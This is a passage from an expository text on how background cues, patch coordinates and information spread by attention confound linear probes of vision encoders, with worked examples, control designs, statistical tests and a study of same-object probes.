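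### How the background reaches the object's patches

Background information enters an object's patches most directly through the background pixels in patches at the object's border. Using only patches that the object fully covers excludes those pixels, but background information can still arrive through attention. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) used only such patches and compared their hidden states with and without the surrounding scene. The average cosine similarity was 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL. Border pixels cannot explain this change, so it must have come through attention, although some of it may be a response to the empty surroundings.

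Both routes help a probe only if scenes are related to labels, and that relationship is the third route. If most boats in the training photographs are on water, fitting a boat probe gives weight to any feature direction that indicates water, even if annotators marked only the boats. The encoder may also have learned the association earlier, from captions that mention boats and harbours together. It could then produce some of the features of water for a boat in a car park.

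### Boats on water

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 photographs of boats and 1,000 of other vehicles (all numbers here are invented). Of these, 80% of the boats and 10% of the other vehicles are on water. A probe that predicts "boat" whenever it detects water classifies 800 boats and 900 other vehicles correctly, so it scores 85% without using any information about the vehicles themselves. If it detects water correctly only 95% of the time, it still scores 81.5%.

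The probe's score depends as much on the backgrounds of the other class as on those of the boats. If the other vehicles were jet skis, and 80% of them were also on water, the same probe would score 50%.

If the probe on the boat's patches scores 90%, the five-point gain over the background's 85% may not measure the boat's contribution, because the probe may not use the water at all. Suppose the object's own pixels give a yes-or-no clue that is right 90% of the time in every kind of scene. This clue favours the class it indicates by 9 to 1, while water favours "boat" by 8 to 1 and land favours "other vehicle" by 4.5 to 1. Since the object's clue is stronger than either background, the best probe always follows it, and the background adds nothing to the probe's score.

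Splitting the test by scene distinguishes the two probes:

| Photographs | Number | Follows the water (%) | Follows the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats on water | 800 | 100 | 90 |
| Boats on land | 200 | 0 | 90 |
| Other vehicles on land | 900 | 100 | 90 |
| Other vehicles on water | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| All photographs | 2,000 | 85 | 90 |
| Mean of the four groups | – | 50 | 90 |

This works only if the rare groups have enough photographs. If half of the 100 vehicles on water go into the test set, the standard error for that group is about four points.

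*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses a harder test, in which each animal class appears in only one kind of scene during training and the test includes the reversed pairings. A linear probe that relies on the scene gets those pairings wrong. Because nothing in the training data favors the animal over the scene, this failure shows that the scene was easier to use, but doesn't show what a probe trained on ordinary photographs would do.

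### Background swaps in ImageNet

In a background-swap test, researchers keep the object and change the scene. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built such a test in *Noise or Signal* (2020), using ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, including dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects with a segmentation algorithm and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They also made images with no object. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unedited photographs of the nine classes, where chance is 11.1%.

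| Test image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6 |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 71.2 |
| Object on black | 84.1 |
| Background only, object's box filled with copied background | 43.6 |

The most informative comparison is between a background from the object's own class and one from a random class. Both involve cutting and pasting, so the 14.3-point difference mostly reflects the class information in the background. Across all the models in the study, this gap was 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points after training on all of ImageNet.

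Two of the study's other figures need more careful interpretation. Xiao and colleagues estimate that a classifier needed the background for about 35% of test images, because it was right on the original and wrong once the background was random. That figure also includes errors caused by editing the images. In a ResNet-50 trained on the smaller version of the dataset, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.8% with a background from the right class, then to 53.6% with a random one. More than a third of the drop therefore occurred without any change in the background's class. They also report that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the classifier output the background's class. This figure comes from a search for the worst case, so it is weak evidence about typical photographs.

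The study also found that a network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone. This suggests that researchers can break the link between scene and label by training a probe on similar composites, although attention still carries information about the scene into the object's tokens.

These classifiers were convolutional networks that labelled whole images. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models, including many vision transformers, on 1,137 scenes with the object removed. Among 1,000 possible classes, six representative models still predicted the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of their wrong predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

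The team then pasted objects into these scenes and ranked the pairings by how different the object's class was from the scene's original class. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairings to the least similar, depending on the model. Some cutouts were harder to recognise than others. Adjusting for this and for differences in background, placement and size reduced the average decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points. Pasting the same objects into every type of scene would avoid much of this problem.

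Bersch and colleagues applied a vision transformer's classification head to its individual patch tokens. In misclassified images, the tokens were evenly split between the object's class and the background's or leaned towards the background until the last layer. A patch token can apparently indicate the class that usually goes with a scene even when no object of that class is present. But the count covers the whole image, so it does not show how often this happens at the object's own patches.

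### When the background is not to blame

CLIP models also do worse when animals appear in unusual places. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. CLIP recognised waterbirds 88.3% of the time on water and 70.1% on land. CounterAnimal, a later benchmark, uses unedited photographs of animals in common and uncommon settings. *SwordBench* (2026) gives polar bears on grass as an example of an uncommon setting, and interprets CLIP's lower accuracy in such settings as a sign that it relies partly on the background.

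Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that interpretation and argue that unusual viewpoints, changes in size and confusion between similar species cause many of the errors. To test this, they grouped CLIP's patch tokens into clusters, blocked attention to one cluster at a time, and measured how much the similarity between image and caption fell. They then checked whether the most influential regions for each wrong answer lay on the animal or in the background.

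CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common set and 46.6% of the uncommon set, but the background drove only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in the two sets, which explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5 percentage-point gap between them. About 60% of the errors across both sets were confusions between animals that look alike.

These figures may understate the background's role. The main text of *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking attention in every layer, but the supplement describes blocking it only in the final layer. If the supplement is right, the animal's tokens had already taken in information from the background, and the method would attribute any error caused by that information to the animal.

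However, a different method supports the same conclusion. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the background with grey and enlarged the animal before encoding the image. On CounterAnimal, the gap between common and uncommon settings stayed at about 10 points for one CLIP model and 6 for another. On Waterbirds, the same treatment raised worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0%. This difference makes sense because Waterbirds changes the scene behind pasted birds, whereas CounterAnimal compares different photographs, in which the animals' pose, size and visibility can also vary. One weakness is that the method used the correct label to choose which segment of the image was the animal, although on Waterbirds it did almost as well as using true outlines.

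Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to control these factors. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. Further edits changed the object's size, the viewpoint and the framing, for a total of 396,000 images. Changing only the background lowered CLIP's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, but by more than 50 points for some classes and hardly at all for others. The background caused 15.6% of the errors, and 33.9% once the objects were also smaller. For example, CLIP labelled a small elephant on a railway track as a freight car.

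Patch size also seems to matter. In a set of 18 CLIP variants, the background caused 50.7% of the small-object errors made by a model with 32-pixel patches, compared with 30.5% for a model with 16-pixel patches and the same training data. Larger patches mix more background into the tokens of a small object, which may explain part of the difference.

### A property the image does not show

A probe can also succeed by using an association with the object itself. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested whether encoders represent an object's typical colour in images without colour. They collected up to five images for each of 708 object classes, converted them to greyscale, and evened out the brightness levels in each image. Linear probes then predicted one of ten colours from the mean of all patch tokens.

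They split the five folds by class, so every banana picture was either in the training set or in the test set. The probe therefore could not memorise that bananas are yellow. To get a grey banana right, it had to use something that bananas share with other yellow things, such as a resemblance to lemons. The best layer of each encoder gave these results:

| Encoder | Accuracy on greyscale images (%) |
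|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 43.8 |
| SigLIP | 42.4 |
| CLIP | 41.5 |
| Masked autoencoder | 40.3 |
| Swin-V2 | 40.2 |
| Always guessing the most common colour | 14.0 |

Accuracy was 33 to 40 points higher on the colour originals, so much of a normal colour probe's success comes from visible colour. To check that no colour information survived the conversion to greyscale, Chen and colleagues used pairs of pictures with recoloured objects. In greyscale, a probe could not recover the false colour, but it could still predict the object's typical colour.

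The predicted colour is related to the object's identity. In later layers of four of the encoders, about 55% to 65% of the colour predictions matched the typical colour of the object that a second probe identified. Chen and colleagues don't treat this link as a confound, because they claim that encoders make an object's typical colour available through what the object is. It would be a serious confound for a study that claims to decode an object's actual colour in the image. Such a study should use objects that come in many colours, such as mugs, or recolour its objects.

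The background may contribute here too, because the probe pooled every patch in the image. The probe could predict "green" for a frog from a leafy background, and splitting by class would not prevent this, since many green things live among leaves. The results therefore do not show that the colour information is in the object's patches.

### Erasing the object

An *object-removed readout* erases or replaces the object before encoding, then pools the tokens at the positions the object covered. Training a new probe on these tokens shows how well the scene predicts the label. Applying the original probe without retraining shows how well that probe can predict the label from the scene alone. In the boat example, a new probe could reach 85% even if the original probe did not use the water and fell to about 50%. Both scores may include patch-coordinate leakage, because the tokens still come from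 the object's original positions.

Every way of erasing an object leaves its own traces. The simplest method, filling the object's outline with grey or black, leaves a boat-shaped hole where a boat was. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the ResNet-50 in the table above scored 55.8% when black filled the object's outline and 34.0% when black filled its whole bounding box. Shape probably explains much of the difference, though the box also hides more background. Even a box reveals the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on images that showed only backgrounds, roughly twice the chance level. Using boxes of the same size and proportions for both classes would prevent this, but would hide more of the scene.

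A plain fill also affects the tokens around it. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, made the opposite edit, keeping the object and turning everything else grey. They averaged the features inside the object's mask and searched about 845,000 other objects for the closest match. Ten encoders kept 28% to 67% of their original accuracy at finding an object of the same category. On average they kept 20% for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest third. When a search failed, the object's features had typically moved towards those of objects on plain backgrounds. The object's tokens evidently contained information from the grey background, even though the average excluded the grey patches.

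Part of this loss comes from comparing edited images with unedited ones. But accuracy also fell in all ten encoders when Meivar and Avidan pasted objects into random real scenes, so the grey fill does not explain all of it. The largest DINOv2 model kept 67% of its accuracy when the surroundings were greyed out and 76% when they were blurred. It kept 63% when the background pixels were shuffled, which preserves their colours but destroys their layout. Blurring therefore leaves some information about the scene, and blurring an object such as a boat would probably leave some information about the object.

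Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with plausible scenery, removes the obvious outline, but the model may paint in an object that usually appears in such a scene. Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting because a model might fill a gap on a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues found that automatic inpainting often left repeated textures or parts of the object, so they supervised the process and inspected every background. Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed one object per photograph and checked whether a vision-language model still reported it. Someone has to inspect the image to tell whether such a report came from context or from leftover pixels.

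A boat's wake, shadow and reflection lie outside its outline, so they can remain after inpainting and reveal that a boat was there. Unlike the water, they would not exist without the boat, so researchers should erase them too before measuring what the background alone predicts.

Replacing the boat with another object avoids leaving a hole but introduces new information. A car in the boat's place will push the probe towards "car", so a low score doesn't show that the background was uninformative. The method in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) enlarges the object's mask into a box and uses a generative model to paint a new object there. This hides the old outline, but the box's size can still be a clue. The paper reports that some stronger image generators tended to lose the ability to paint objects that don't belong in a scene. With such a generator, the replacement might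 depend on the background.

Swapping the background while keeping the object tests whether a probe's prediction depends on the object or the scene. Cutting and pasting leaves hard edges, traces of the old background and mismatched lighting. Image-editing models produce smoother results but can alter the object. In a check of COVAR's edits, 41 people rated how well the object was preserved at 4.86 out of 5, though people could easily miss changes that affect an encoder.

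A sham edit can measure how much the editing itself lowers the score. For a swap, the sham edit pastes the boat onto another stretch of water. For an erasure, it erases an area of water of the same size and leaves the boat in place. If the sham edit lowers the score by ten points, a ten-point drop after the real edit is no evidence about the background. Agreement between two methods with different artefacts, such as inpainting and equal-sized boxes, is also more convincing than either result alone.

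### When context counts as evidence

Whether water is a confound depends on the claim. If a harbour operator wants to find photographs that contain boats, water is legitimate evidence as long as future photographs have a similar mix of scenes. But a probe that relies on water would not show that the encoder recognises boats by their appearance, since it would fail on a boat on a trailer. It also would not show that the boat's patches contain evidence of the object, even if the scene makes the encoder's predictions more accurate.

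Context is most useful when the object is small or blurred, and Xiao and colleagues note that people rely on it too. Meivar and Avidan caution that their measure shows how much an encoder depends on context, not whether that dependence is a mistake. A large drop after erasing the scene may mean that the object, such as a boat, covered too few pixels to be identified without it.

Some properties are defined partly by an object's surroundings. Whether a boat is moored depends on its rope and the quay, so a probe for "moored" that ignored everything outside the hull would miss the relevant evidence. If the probe works properly, its accuracy should fall when the quay is erased.

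## Comparing object patches with blank and background controls

Patch coordinates, background cues and broadcast information can each raise the score of a probe for mugs, so a researcher needs to control for all three, using the same photographs and the same number of patches. *Sparse Groundings* builds these controls into a benchmark with three readouts. The object readout pools the tokens that cover an object. The *blank same-footprint readout* pools the tokens at the same positions in a uniform image, which keeps the coordinates but removes the content. The *matched-background readout* pools the same number of tokens from the object's surroundings, which keeps the scene but excludes the object's own patches.

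The benchmark tests seven properties: identity, colour, position, scale, spatial relations, counting, and robustness to distractors. It covers six vision encoders and two sparse-autoencoder bases, which re-express an encoder's tokens as combinations of learned features. The controlled tests place objects on a grey canvas, and another test uses photographs.

The controls had their clearest effect on position. From SigLIP 2's object patches, a probe predicted which cell of a 7-by-7 grid contained the object with a balanced accuracy of 0.991, where guessing would give 0.02. The same patches of a blank image gave 0.998, and blank-image accuracy was at least 0.978 for all eight representations. High accuracy on object patches is therefore weak evidence that the encoder keeps track of where objects are.

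### How patch selection gives away the location

The blank image contains no object, so the answer must have come from the choice of patches. Suppose the encoder has a 14-by-14 grid of patches, each of the 49 cells contains four of them, and the object exactly fills one cell. Let $S_y$ be the four patches of cell $y$. At the input of an encoder with absolute position encoding, every patch of the blank image has the same content vector $b$ plus its own position vector $p_i$. Pooling over the footprint gives

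$$z_y=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i\in S_y}(b+p_i)=b+\bar{p}_y.$$

In the whole dataset, the probe receives only 49 different inputs, one for each answer. A linear classifier can give cell $k$ the score

$$s_k(z)=2z_k^{\top}z-\lVert z_k\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2-\lVert z-z_k\rVert^2,$$

which is highest for the cell whose vector lies closest to the input. As long as the 49 vectors differ, this classifier is always right. Later layers transform the vectors, but the image never changes, so the probe still receives 49 fixed inputs and the argument still holds.

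When an object is present, its colour, shape and size also affect the tokens. These effects are noise for a position probe, which probably explains why the object readout scored slightly lower than the blank one.

The annotator chose the patches based on where the object was, so the probe's input already contained the answer. An encoder that encoded every object's location perfectly and one that encoded nothing about objects could both produce these scores. The test therefore cannot show whether SigLIP 2 encodes where objects are. It also does not distinguish between encoders, since the derivation predicts a near-perfect blank score for any encoder whose blank-image tokens differ by position.

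A low score on a blank image would be harder to interpret, because a rotary encoder without extra tokens scores at chance there even if its tokens encode position in real photographs. The coordinates-only baseline avoids this problem.

Choosing the patches can also solve part of a task that is not about location. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) probed vision-language models on diagrams, and one task was to name the colour of node A. The probe was meant to identify node A and then find its colour. On patches that contained coloured nodes, it reached 100% by predicting the colour of the patch, without identifying the node. Other probes in the study used the shape or position of patches in a similar way.

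To fix this, the paper added diagrams without node A to the training data, labelled "N/A", so that a patch's colour no longer determined the label. A mug study could do the same with photographs that have the object erased. This would help only partly in the 49-cell test, because the probe would have to detect that the patches show an object but could still get the cell from their coordinates.

### A fairer test of location

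A fairer test gives the probe the same patches in every image. A blank image then produces the same input for every label, so balanced accuracy is exactly 1 in 49. Any higher score must come from the content of the images.

The simplest fixed readout is the mean of all patch tokens. If the encoder only added position to content, so that every token were $x_i=c_i+p_i$, the mean over the grid would be $\bar{c}+\bar{p}$, which on a plain canvas is the same wherever the object lies. The mean can therefore reveal the object's location only if the encoder combines content and position in some other way, for example through an MLP that responds more strongly to mugs on the left.

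Kutluozen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on DINOv3, using computer-drawn scenes of people and animals. With a fixed penalty on the regression weights, the mean of all patch tokens explained 82% of the variance in position, and the class token explained 88%. The mean did better than the class token on the small animals (91% against 87%) but worse on the larger people (77% against 89%). Patch selection cannot explain these scores, so they are evidence that DINOv3's features depend on where objects are. Training may not have produced all of this dependence, because much of the position could also be recovered from the untrained network in the same study.

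Another option is to average the tokens within each cell of a coarse grid. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), which studies models that control robots, does this with a fixed 4-by-4 grid and predicts the objects' centres from the cell averages. This is easier than using the global mean, because a cell whose average differs from the others can reveal where an object is. On a grey canvas, the average brightness of each cell might be enough to locate the object, so the test needs a raw-pixel baseline on the same grid.

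The same paper trains a probe at every token to predict the vector from that token to each object's centre. This avoids selecting patches by the object's location, but the token's coordinates still help the probe because the target depends on where the token is. If token and object positions are independent and spread evenly over the frame, half of the variance in the target comes from the token's position. A probe that decoded only this position would have an $R^2$ of 0.5 without detecting any object, so the baseline is 0.5 rather than zero.

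A learned selector is a third way to avoid the leak. The foveated readout of Michalkiewicz and colleagues weights patches by their features and uses no annotated locations, so on a blank image it would produce the same vector every time. In their test on photographs, it concentrated on the equivalent of about five of the 729 patches. If a readout like this selects the mug's patches and their coordinates can be decoded from the pooled tokens, that position information is evidence about the encoder, because the readout found the patches using the encoder's own features.

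### Six combinations of image and patches

The controls mattered for identity and attributes as well as position. On every encoder in *Sparse Groundings*, probes could recover these properties from non-object patches as well as from object patches. The benchmark's three readouts are not enough to interpret this result. The table below lists the sources that can contribute to the score for each combination of image content and probe location.

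| Image | Footprint patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | Object evidence, broadcast information, background cues, coordinates | Broadcast information, background cues, coordinates |
| Object removed | Background cues, traces of the edit, coordinates | Background cues, traces of the edit, coordinates |
| Blank | Coordinates | Coordinates |

No single cell isolates object evidence, so a researcher can only establish it by comparing cells. *Sparse Groundings* uses both top-row cells and the blank footprint.

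The matched-background readout can pick up both broadcast information and background cues. If a probe predicts "mug" from four wall patches 85% of the time, attention may have copied information from the mug to the wall, or the wall may belong to a kitchen, where mugs are common. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations, but reading the same patches after erasing the mug can. If the score stays at 85%, the scene is enough to explain it. If it falls to chance, the information came from the mug, provided that the erasure itself did not disrupt the tokens.

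The comparison matters less when the object sits alone on a grey canvas. A uniform background cannot predict what the object is, so if probes recover its identity from the surrounding patches, attention has almost certainly carried it there. In photographs, attention may have carried the identity to those patches, or the background itself may predict the object.

The researcher also has to choose the background patches with care, because they can reveal where the object is. Suppose the background readout pools all 192 patches outside a four-patch footprint. On a blank image, with $m$ as the mean of all 196 tokens, the pooled vector is

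$$\frac{196\,m-4z_y}{192}=\frac{49\,m-z_y}{48}.$$

The position signal is 48 times weaker than in the footprint and has the opposite sign, but a blank image has no content to mask it, so a linear probe could still classify every image correctly. Pooling four patches at a fixed distance to the left of the object would leak its position at almost full strength. A better rule is to use the object's footprint from another photograph, chosen at random without regard to the label, and to choose again if that footprint overlaps the object. The selected patches form a compact block, like the original ones. Avoiding overlap still leaks some information about the object's position, which the blank background cell can measure.

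The object-removed row can also serve as a filter. Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only objects that all three of their vision-language models named in the original photograph and failed to name after inpainting. This left 2,248 of 6,403 annotated objects, though some of the others were excluded because a model had missed them in the original photograph. The filter suits models that choose among many categories, but it is too severe with two classes. When a scene probe is wrong in a two-class task, it has predicted the other class, so the filter would keep only photographs with misleading scenes.

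### Photographs and the masked autoencoder

*Sparse Groundings* repeated its comparison on boxes around objects in LVIS, a dataset of annotated photographs. In five of the six encoders, the object readout scored above the stronger of the two controls. In the sixth, the masked autoencoder (MAE), the matched background scored highest. The grey-canvas tests had split the encoders the same way, so the split does not depend on the artificial images.

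If a probe on the object's patches beats the stronger control, that is good but not sufficient evidence that the patches encode the object. The patches can combine the object's coordinates with background cues, and neither control contains both. Suppose position and scene are independent, graded clues with normal noise, and each alone supports 70% accuracy. Together they support 77%, so the probe could beat both controls by seven points with no evidence from the object itself. Probing the same patches after erasing the object would reveal this, because they would still contain both clues.

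A background readout may match the object readout because attention has copied object information into the background patches, so MAE's result does not show that its object patches lack object evidence. An encoder's object readout can also score below the background control because its object tokens hold little information that a linear probe can use.

MAE also stood out in *ViSAEBench*, where Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 sparse autoencoders on the features of five vision transformers of the same size. The learned features had strong spatial structure in the other four encoders, but none beyond chance in MAE, whatever the autoencoder's settings. This fits with MAE holding less information specifically at the object, although the study did not compare objects with backgrounds.

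In the same study, the choice of encoder explained more than 90% of the variance on three of seven metrics and more than 60% on five. Results from a sparse-autoencoder basis therefore probably depend heavily on the underlying encoder, so agreement across the eight representations in *Sparse Groundings* is weaker evidence than agreement across eight separately trained encoders would be.

### A worked audit

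Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an encoder holds information about mugs at the mug's patches (all numbers here are invented). The test set has 200 photographs of mugs and 200 of other tabletop objects, with one object per photograph. Every readout averages four patch tokens from the same layer. The researcher trains a new linear probe for each of the six cells, always on the same training photographs, and obtains these accuracies, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

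| Image | Footprint (%) | Background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 93.0 (90.1–95.1) | 85.0 (81.2–88.2) |
| Object removed | 72.0 (67.4–76.2) | 71.0 (66.4–75.2) |
| Blank | 59.0 (54.1–63.7) | 52.0 (47.1–56.9) |

These are Wilson intervals. If a probe is right on $k$ of $n$ independent photographs, so that its accuracy is $\hat{p}=k/n$, the interval with $z=1.96$ is

$$\frac{k+z^2/2\;\pm\;z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n+z^2/4}}{n+z^2}.$$

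The more familiar interval, $\hat{p}\pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, tends to be too narrow in small samples. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 test cases. Wilson intervals came much closer to their nominal level. The choice makes little difference for a score of 93% on 400 photographs, but it matters for small subgroups and for scores near 100%. Neither interval accounts for variation from training the probe on different photographs.

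All six probes face the same 400 photographs, so the researcher should compare them photograph by photograph. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for this. It counts the photographs that only one of two probes gets right. If the counts are $u$ and $v$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(u-v)^2}{u+v},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The blank footprint scores 59%, and its interval excludes 50%, so the position of the patches weakly predicts the label. Erasing the object but keeping the scene gives 72%, so the surroundings also predict the label, unless the edit left traces that differ between mugs and other objects. The background patches of the same edited photographs score about the same, 71%, and all three scores are well below 93%.

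The probe scores 85% on background patches with the object present, 14 points more than after its removal. Suppose the probe classifies 80 photographs correctly only with the object present and 24 only with it removed. Then $\chi^2=56^2/104=30.2$, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 to 19 points. To test whether the editing caused this difference, the researcher erases an equally large area of desk and leaves the object in place. The probe then scores 84% on the background patches, so editing accounts for about one point. Most of the rest must be object information that attention carried into the background, or visible traces, such as a shadow, that the edit removed along with the object.

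The probe is still eight points more accurate on the footprint than on the background. If it gets 46 photographs right only from the footprint and 14 only from the background, $\chi^2=32^2/60=17.1$, and the interval for the difference is 4 to 12 points. The probe can therefore use more information about the mug at the mug's patches than at other patches, but the information is not confined to the mug's patches.

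Without the object-removed row, the researcher would have had only 93%, 85% and 59%, and could not have explained the 85%. Most of the difference comes from broadcast information, so a map of the probe's scores would still mark large parts of the background as "mug" even if the set of photographs were better balanced. Balancing the photographs would help if the scene were responsible instead.

Suppose the researcher also tests colour, with red and blue objects. Probing the footprint gives 99.5% accuracy (398 of 400), and probing the background gives 98.5% (394 of 400). The Wilson intervals are 98.2–99.9% and 96.8–99.3%. For the footprint, the familiar normal-approximation interval would end at 100.2%, which is impossible. Five photographs are classified correctly only from the footprint, and one only from the background. With only six such photographs, an exact version of McNemar's test is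 better than the approximate formula, and it gives a p-value of 0.22.

Both probes score so close to 100% that even a large difference in signal strength could produce only a small difference in accuracy. Their similar scores therefore do not show that colour information is spread evenly. The readouts that Michalkiewicz and colleagues compared also differed widely only when the scenes were cluttered. When accuracy is this close to its maximum, a harder task is needed, such as one with similar shades or other coloured objects in the scene.

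### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

The 34-point gap between 93% and the blank score of 59% does not measure the amount of object evidence. The same subtraction gives −0.007 for SigLIP 2's position probe, and an amount of information cannot be negative.

Subtracting the control's score assumes that the object's information adds to the control's, but the two may overlap or complement each other. In the boat example, the object's clue explained the entire score of 90%, although the background alone gave 85%. Subtraction can also miss the object's contribution when the clues are complementary. Suppose the scene settles the label in 60% of photographs, the object's visible features independently settle it in 60%, and the probes guess in the rest. Each source alone gives $0.6+0.4\times0.5=80\%$, so subtraction gives zero. But at least one source settles the label in 84% of photographs, so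 using both gives $0.84+0.16\times0.5=92\%$, which is 12 points more than the scene alone.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a better comparison. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ together with the representation $\phi$, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi])-\text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}]).$$

The difference in performance then reflects what the representation adds to the baseline, without penalizing it for lacking information the baseline already has. If performance is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, this difference estimates how much information the probe can use beyond the baseline. They applied this to parts of speech in the language model ELMo, with plain word embeddings as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's performance from each layer's gave the first contextual layer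 an advantage of 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between the layers.

In the mug audit, $B$ could be the footprint tokens from the object-removed photograph, which contain information about the scene and the position. If the probe's loss is 0.86 bits with these alone and 0.37 bits after adding the original footprint tokens, the original tokens provide 0.49 bits beyond the baseline, out of the one bit needed to determine a balanced two-way label. To test locality, $B$ could instead be the background tokens from the original photograph. If adding the footprint tokens lowers the loss from 0.62 to 0.35 bits, they provide 0.27 bits beyond what those four background patches provide. The combined probe has twice as many inputs and can overfit more easily, so it needs its own penalty, chosen on validation photographs. The four background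 patches also cover only part of the scene, so some of the 0.27 bits could come from parts they miss.

When comparing gaps between properties or encoders, the result can also depend on the scale. Suppose identity scores 95% from the footprint and 90% from the background, while size scores 70% and 62%. In percentage points, the gap is larger for size (8 against 5). In log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, it is larger for identity (0.75 against 0.36). Neither scale is the correct one. Psychologists call this the problem of removable interactions. Geoff Loftus explained in a 1978 article that such differences between differences, when the plotted lines do not cross, are tied to the measurement scale and do not support clear conclusions about underlying processes. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) build on his article in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*.

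If the footprint scores higher than the background in one encoder and lower in another, any scale that preserves the order of the scores will show the same reversal. MAE differs from the other five encoders in this way on LVIS. However, a claim that one encoder's object advantage is twice as large as another's depends on the scale.

### Claim cards and evidence profiles

Because the outcome of an audit is a set of comparisons, a single score would hide most of it. *Sparse Groundings* records each result on a *claim card*, which states the property, the controls, the method and the verdict. A card for the invented mug audit could look like this:

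| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Property | Mug or other tabletop object |
| Readout | Mean of four footprint tokens from one layer; linear probe |
| Controls | The five other cells, with four patches each; a sham edit |
| Method | New probe per cell; 400 test photographs; Wilson intervals and McNemar's test |
| The label is decodable | Supported (93%) |
| Object adds to scene and position | Supported (93% against 72%) |
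| More is available at the mug than elsewhere | Supported (93% against 85%) |
| The information is only at the mug | Rejected (background falls from 85% to 71% on removal) |
| The model uses the information | Not tested |

Giving each claim its own verdict keeps readers from taking the 93% as support for all of them. The card should also record inconclusive results, such as the colour comparison at the ceiling, because readers could otherwise mistake the lack of a difference for evidence of equality.

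The benchmark then combines an encoder's cards into an *evidence profile* and deliberately gives no overall groundedness score. In its results, claims about structure separated the encoders differently than claims about position did, so an average over the two would depend on how many tests of each kind the benchmark included.

*Sparse Groundings* also compared the profiles with performance on practical tasks, matching the properties to each task. The profiles aligned with performance on labelling the regions of a scene (ADE20K) and estimating indoor depth (NYUv2), but did not predict how well encoders distinguish similar species (iNat). The link with counting objects (FSC-147) was fragile. There was some evidence of a link with finding the object that a phrase describes (RefCOCO+), under the benchmark's current pooled readout.

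The pattern is plausible because segmentation and depth both need information at the right place, which the controls test, whereas a species classifier can use a summary of the whole image. Gohil and colleagues found a similar limit in sparse autoencoders, where how selectively a feature responded to a single concept also did not predict fine-grained classification. But six encoders are very few for establishing such links. A rank correlation across six encoders has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and testing several properties against five tasks makes it more likely that at least one correlation will reach that level by chance.

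## Testing whether two patches belong to the same object

Some probes take two patches and predict whether both lie on the same object. Such a probe can succeed by using the distance between the patches, a form of coordinate leakage, or by detecting whether they show the same category of thing. In the best-known study, Li and colleagues reached over 90% accuracy and concluded that pretrained vision transformers bind features into objects. Later studies controlled for distance, category or both, and part of that conclusion does not hold under those controls.

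### The quadratic probe

For tokens $x$ and $y$ from the same layer, the main probe of Li and colleagues computes

$$P(\text{same})=\sigma\left(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. $W_1$ and $W_2$ each map a token to a shorter vector. They are identical except that some rows have opposite signs, which makes the score the same whichever patch comes first. The probe compares the two short vectors by their dot product, much as attention compares a query with a key.

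The training data came from ADE20K, a dataset of photographs with outlined objects. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The best layer of each encoder gave these accuracies:

| Encoder | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 86.7 |
| DINOv2, base | 87.5 |
| DINOv2, large | 90.2 |
| DINOv2, giant | 88.8 |
| Supervised, large | 84.2 |
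| CLIP, large | 82.9 |
| Masked autoencoder, large | 76.3 |
| Always "different" | 72.6 |

Li and colleagues concluded that binding depends on the training objective, since MAE barely beat the baseline.

They also compared the quadratic probe with two simpler ones on the large DINOv2 model. A linear probe, which scores each patch and adds the two scores, did much worse. So did a class probe, which predicts each patch's category and computes the probability that the two categories match. They took the linear probe's result as a sign that the encoder stores the same-object relation in quadratic form, and the class probe's result as a sign that it encodes individual objects as well as categories.

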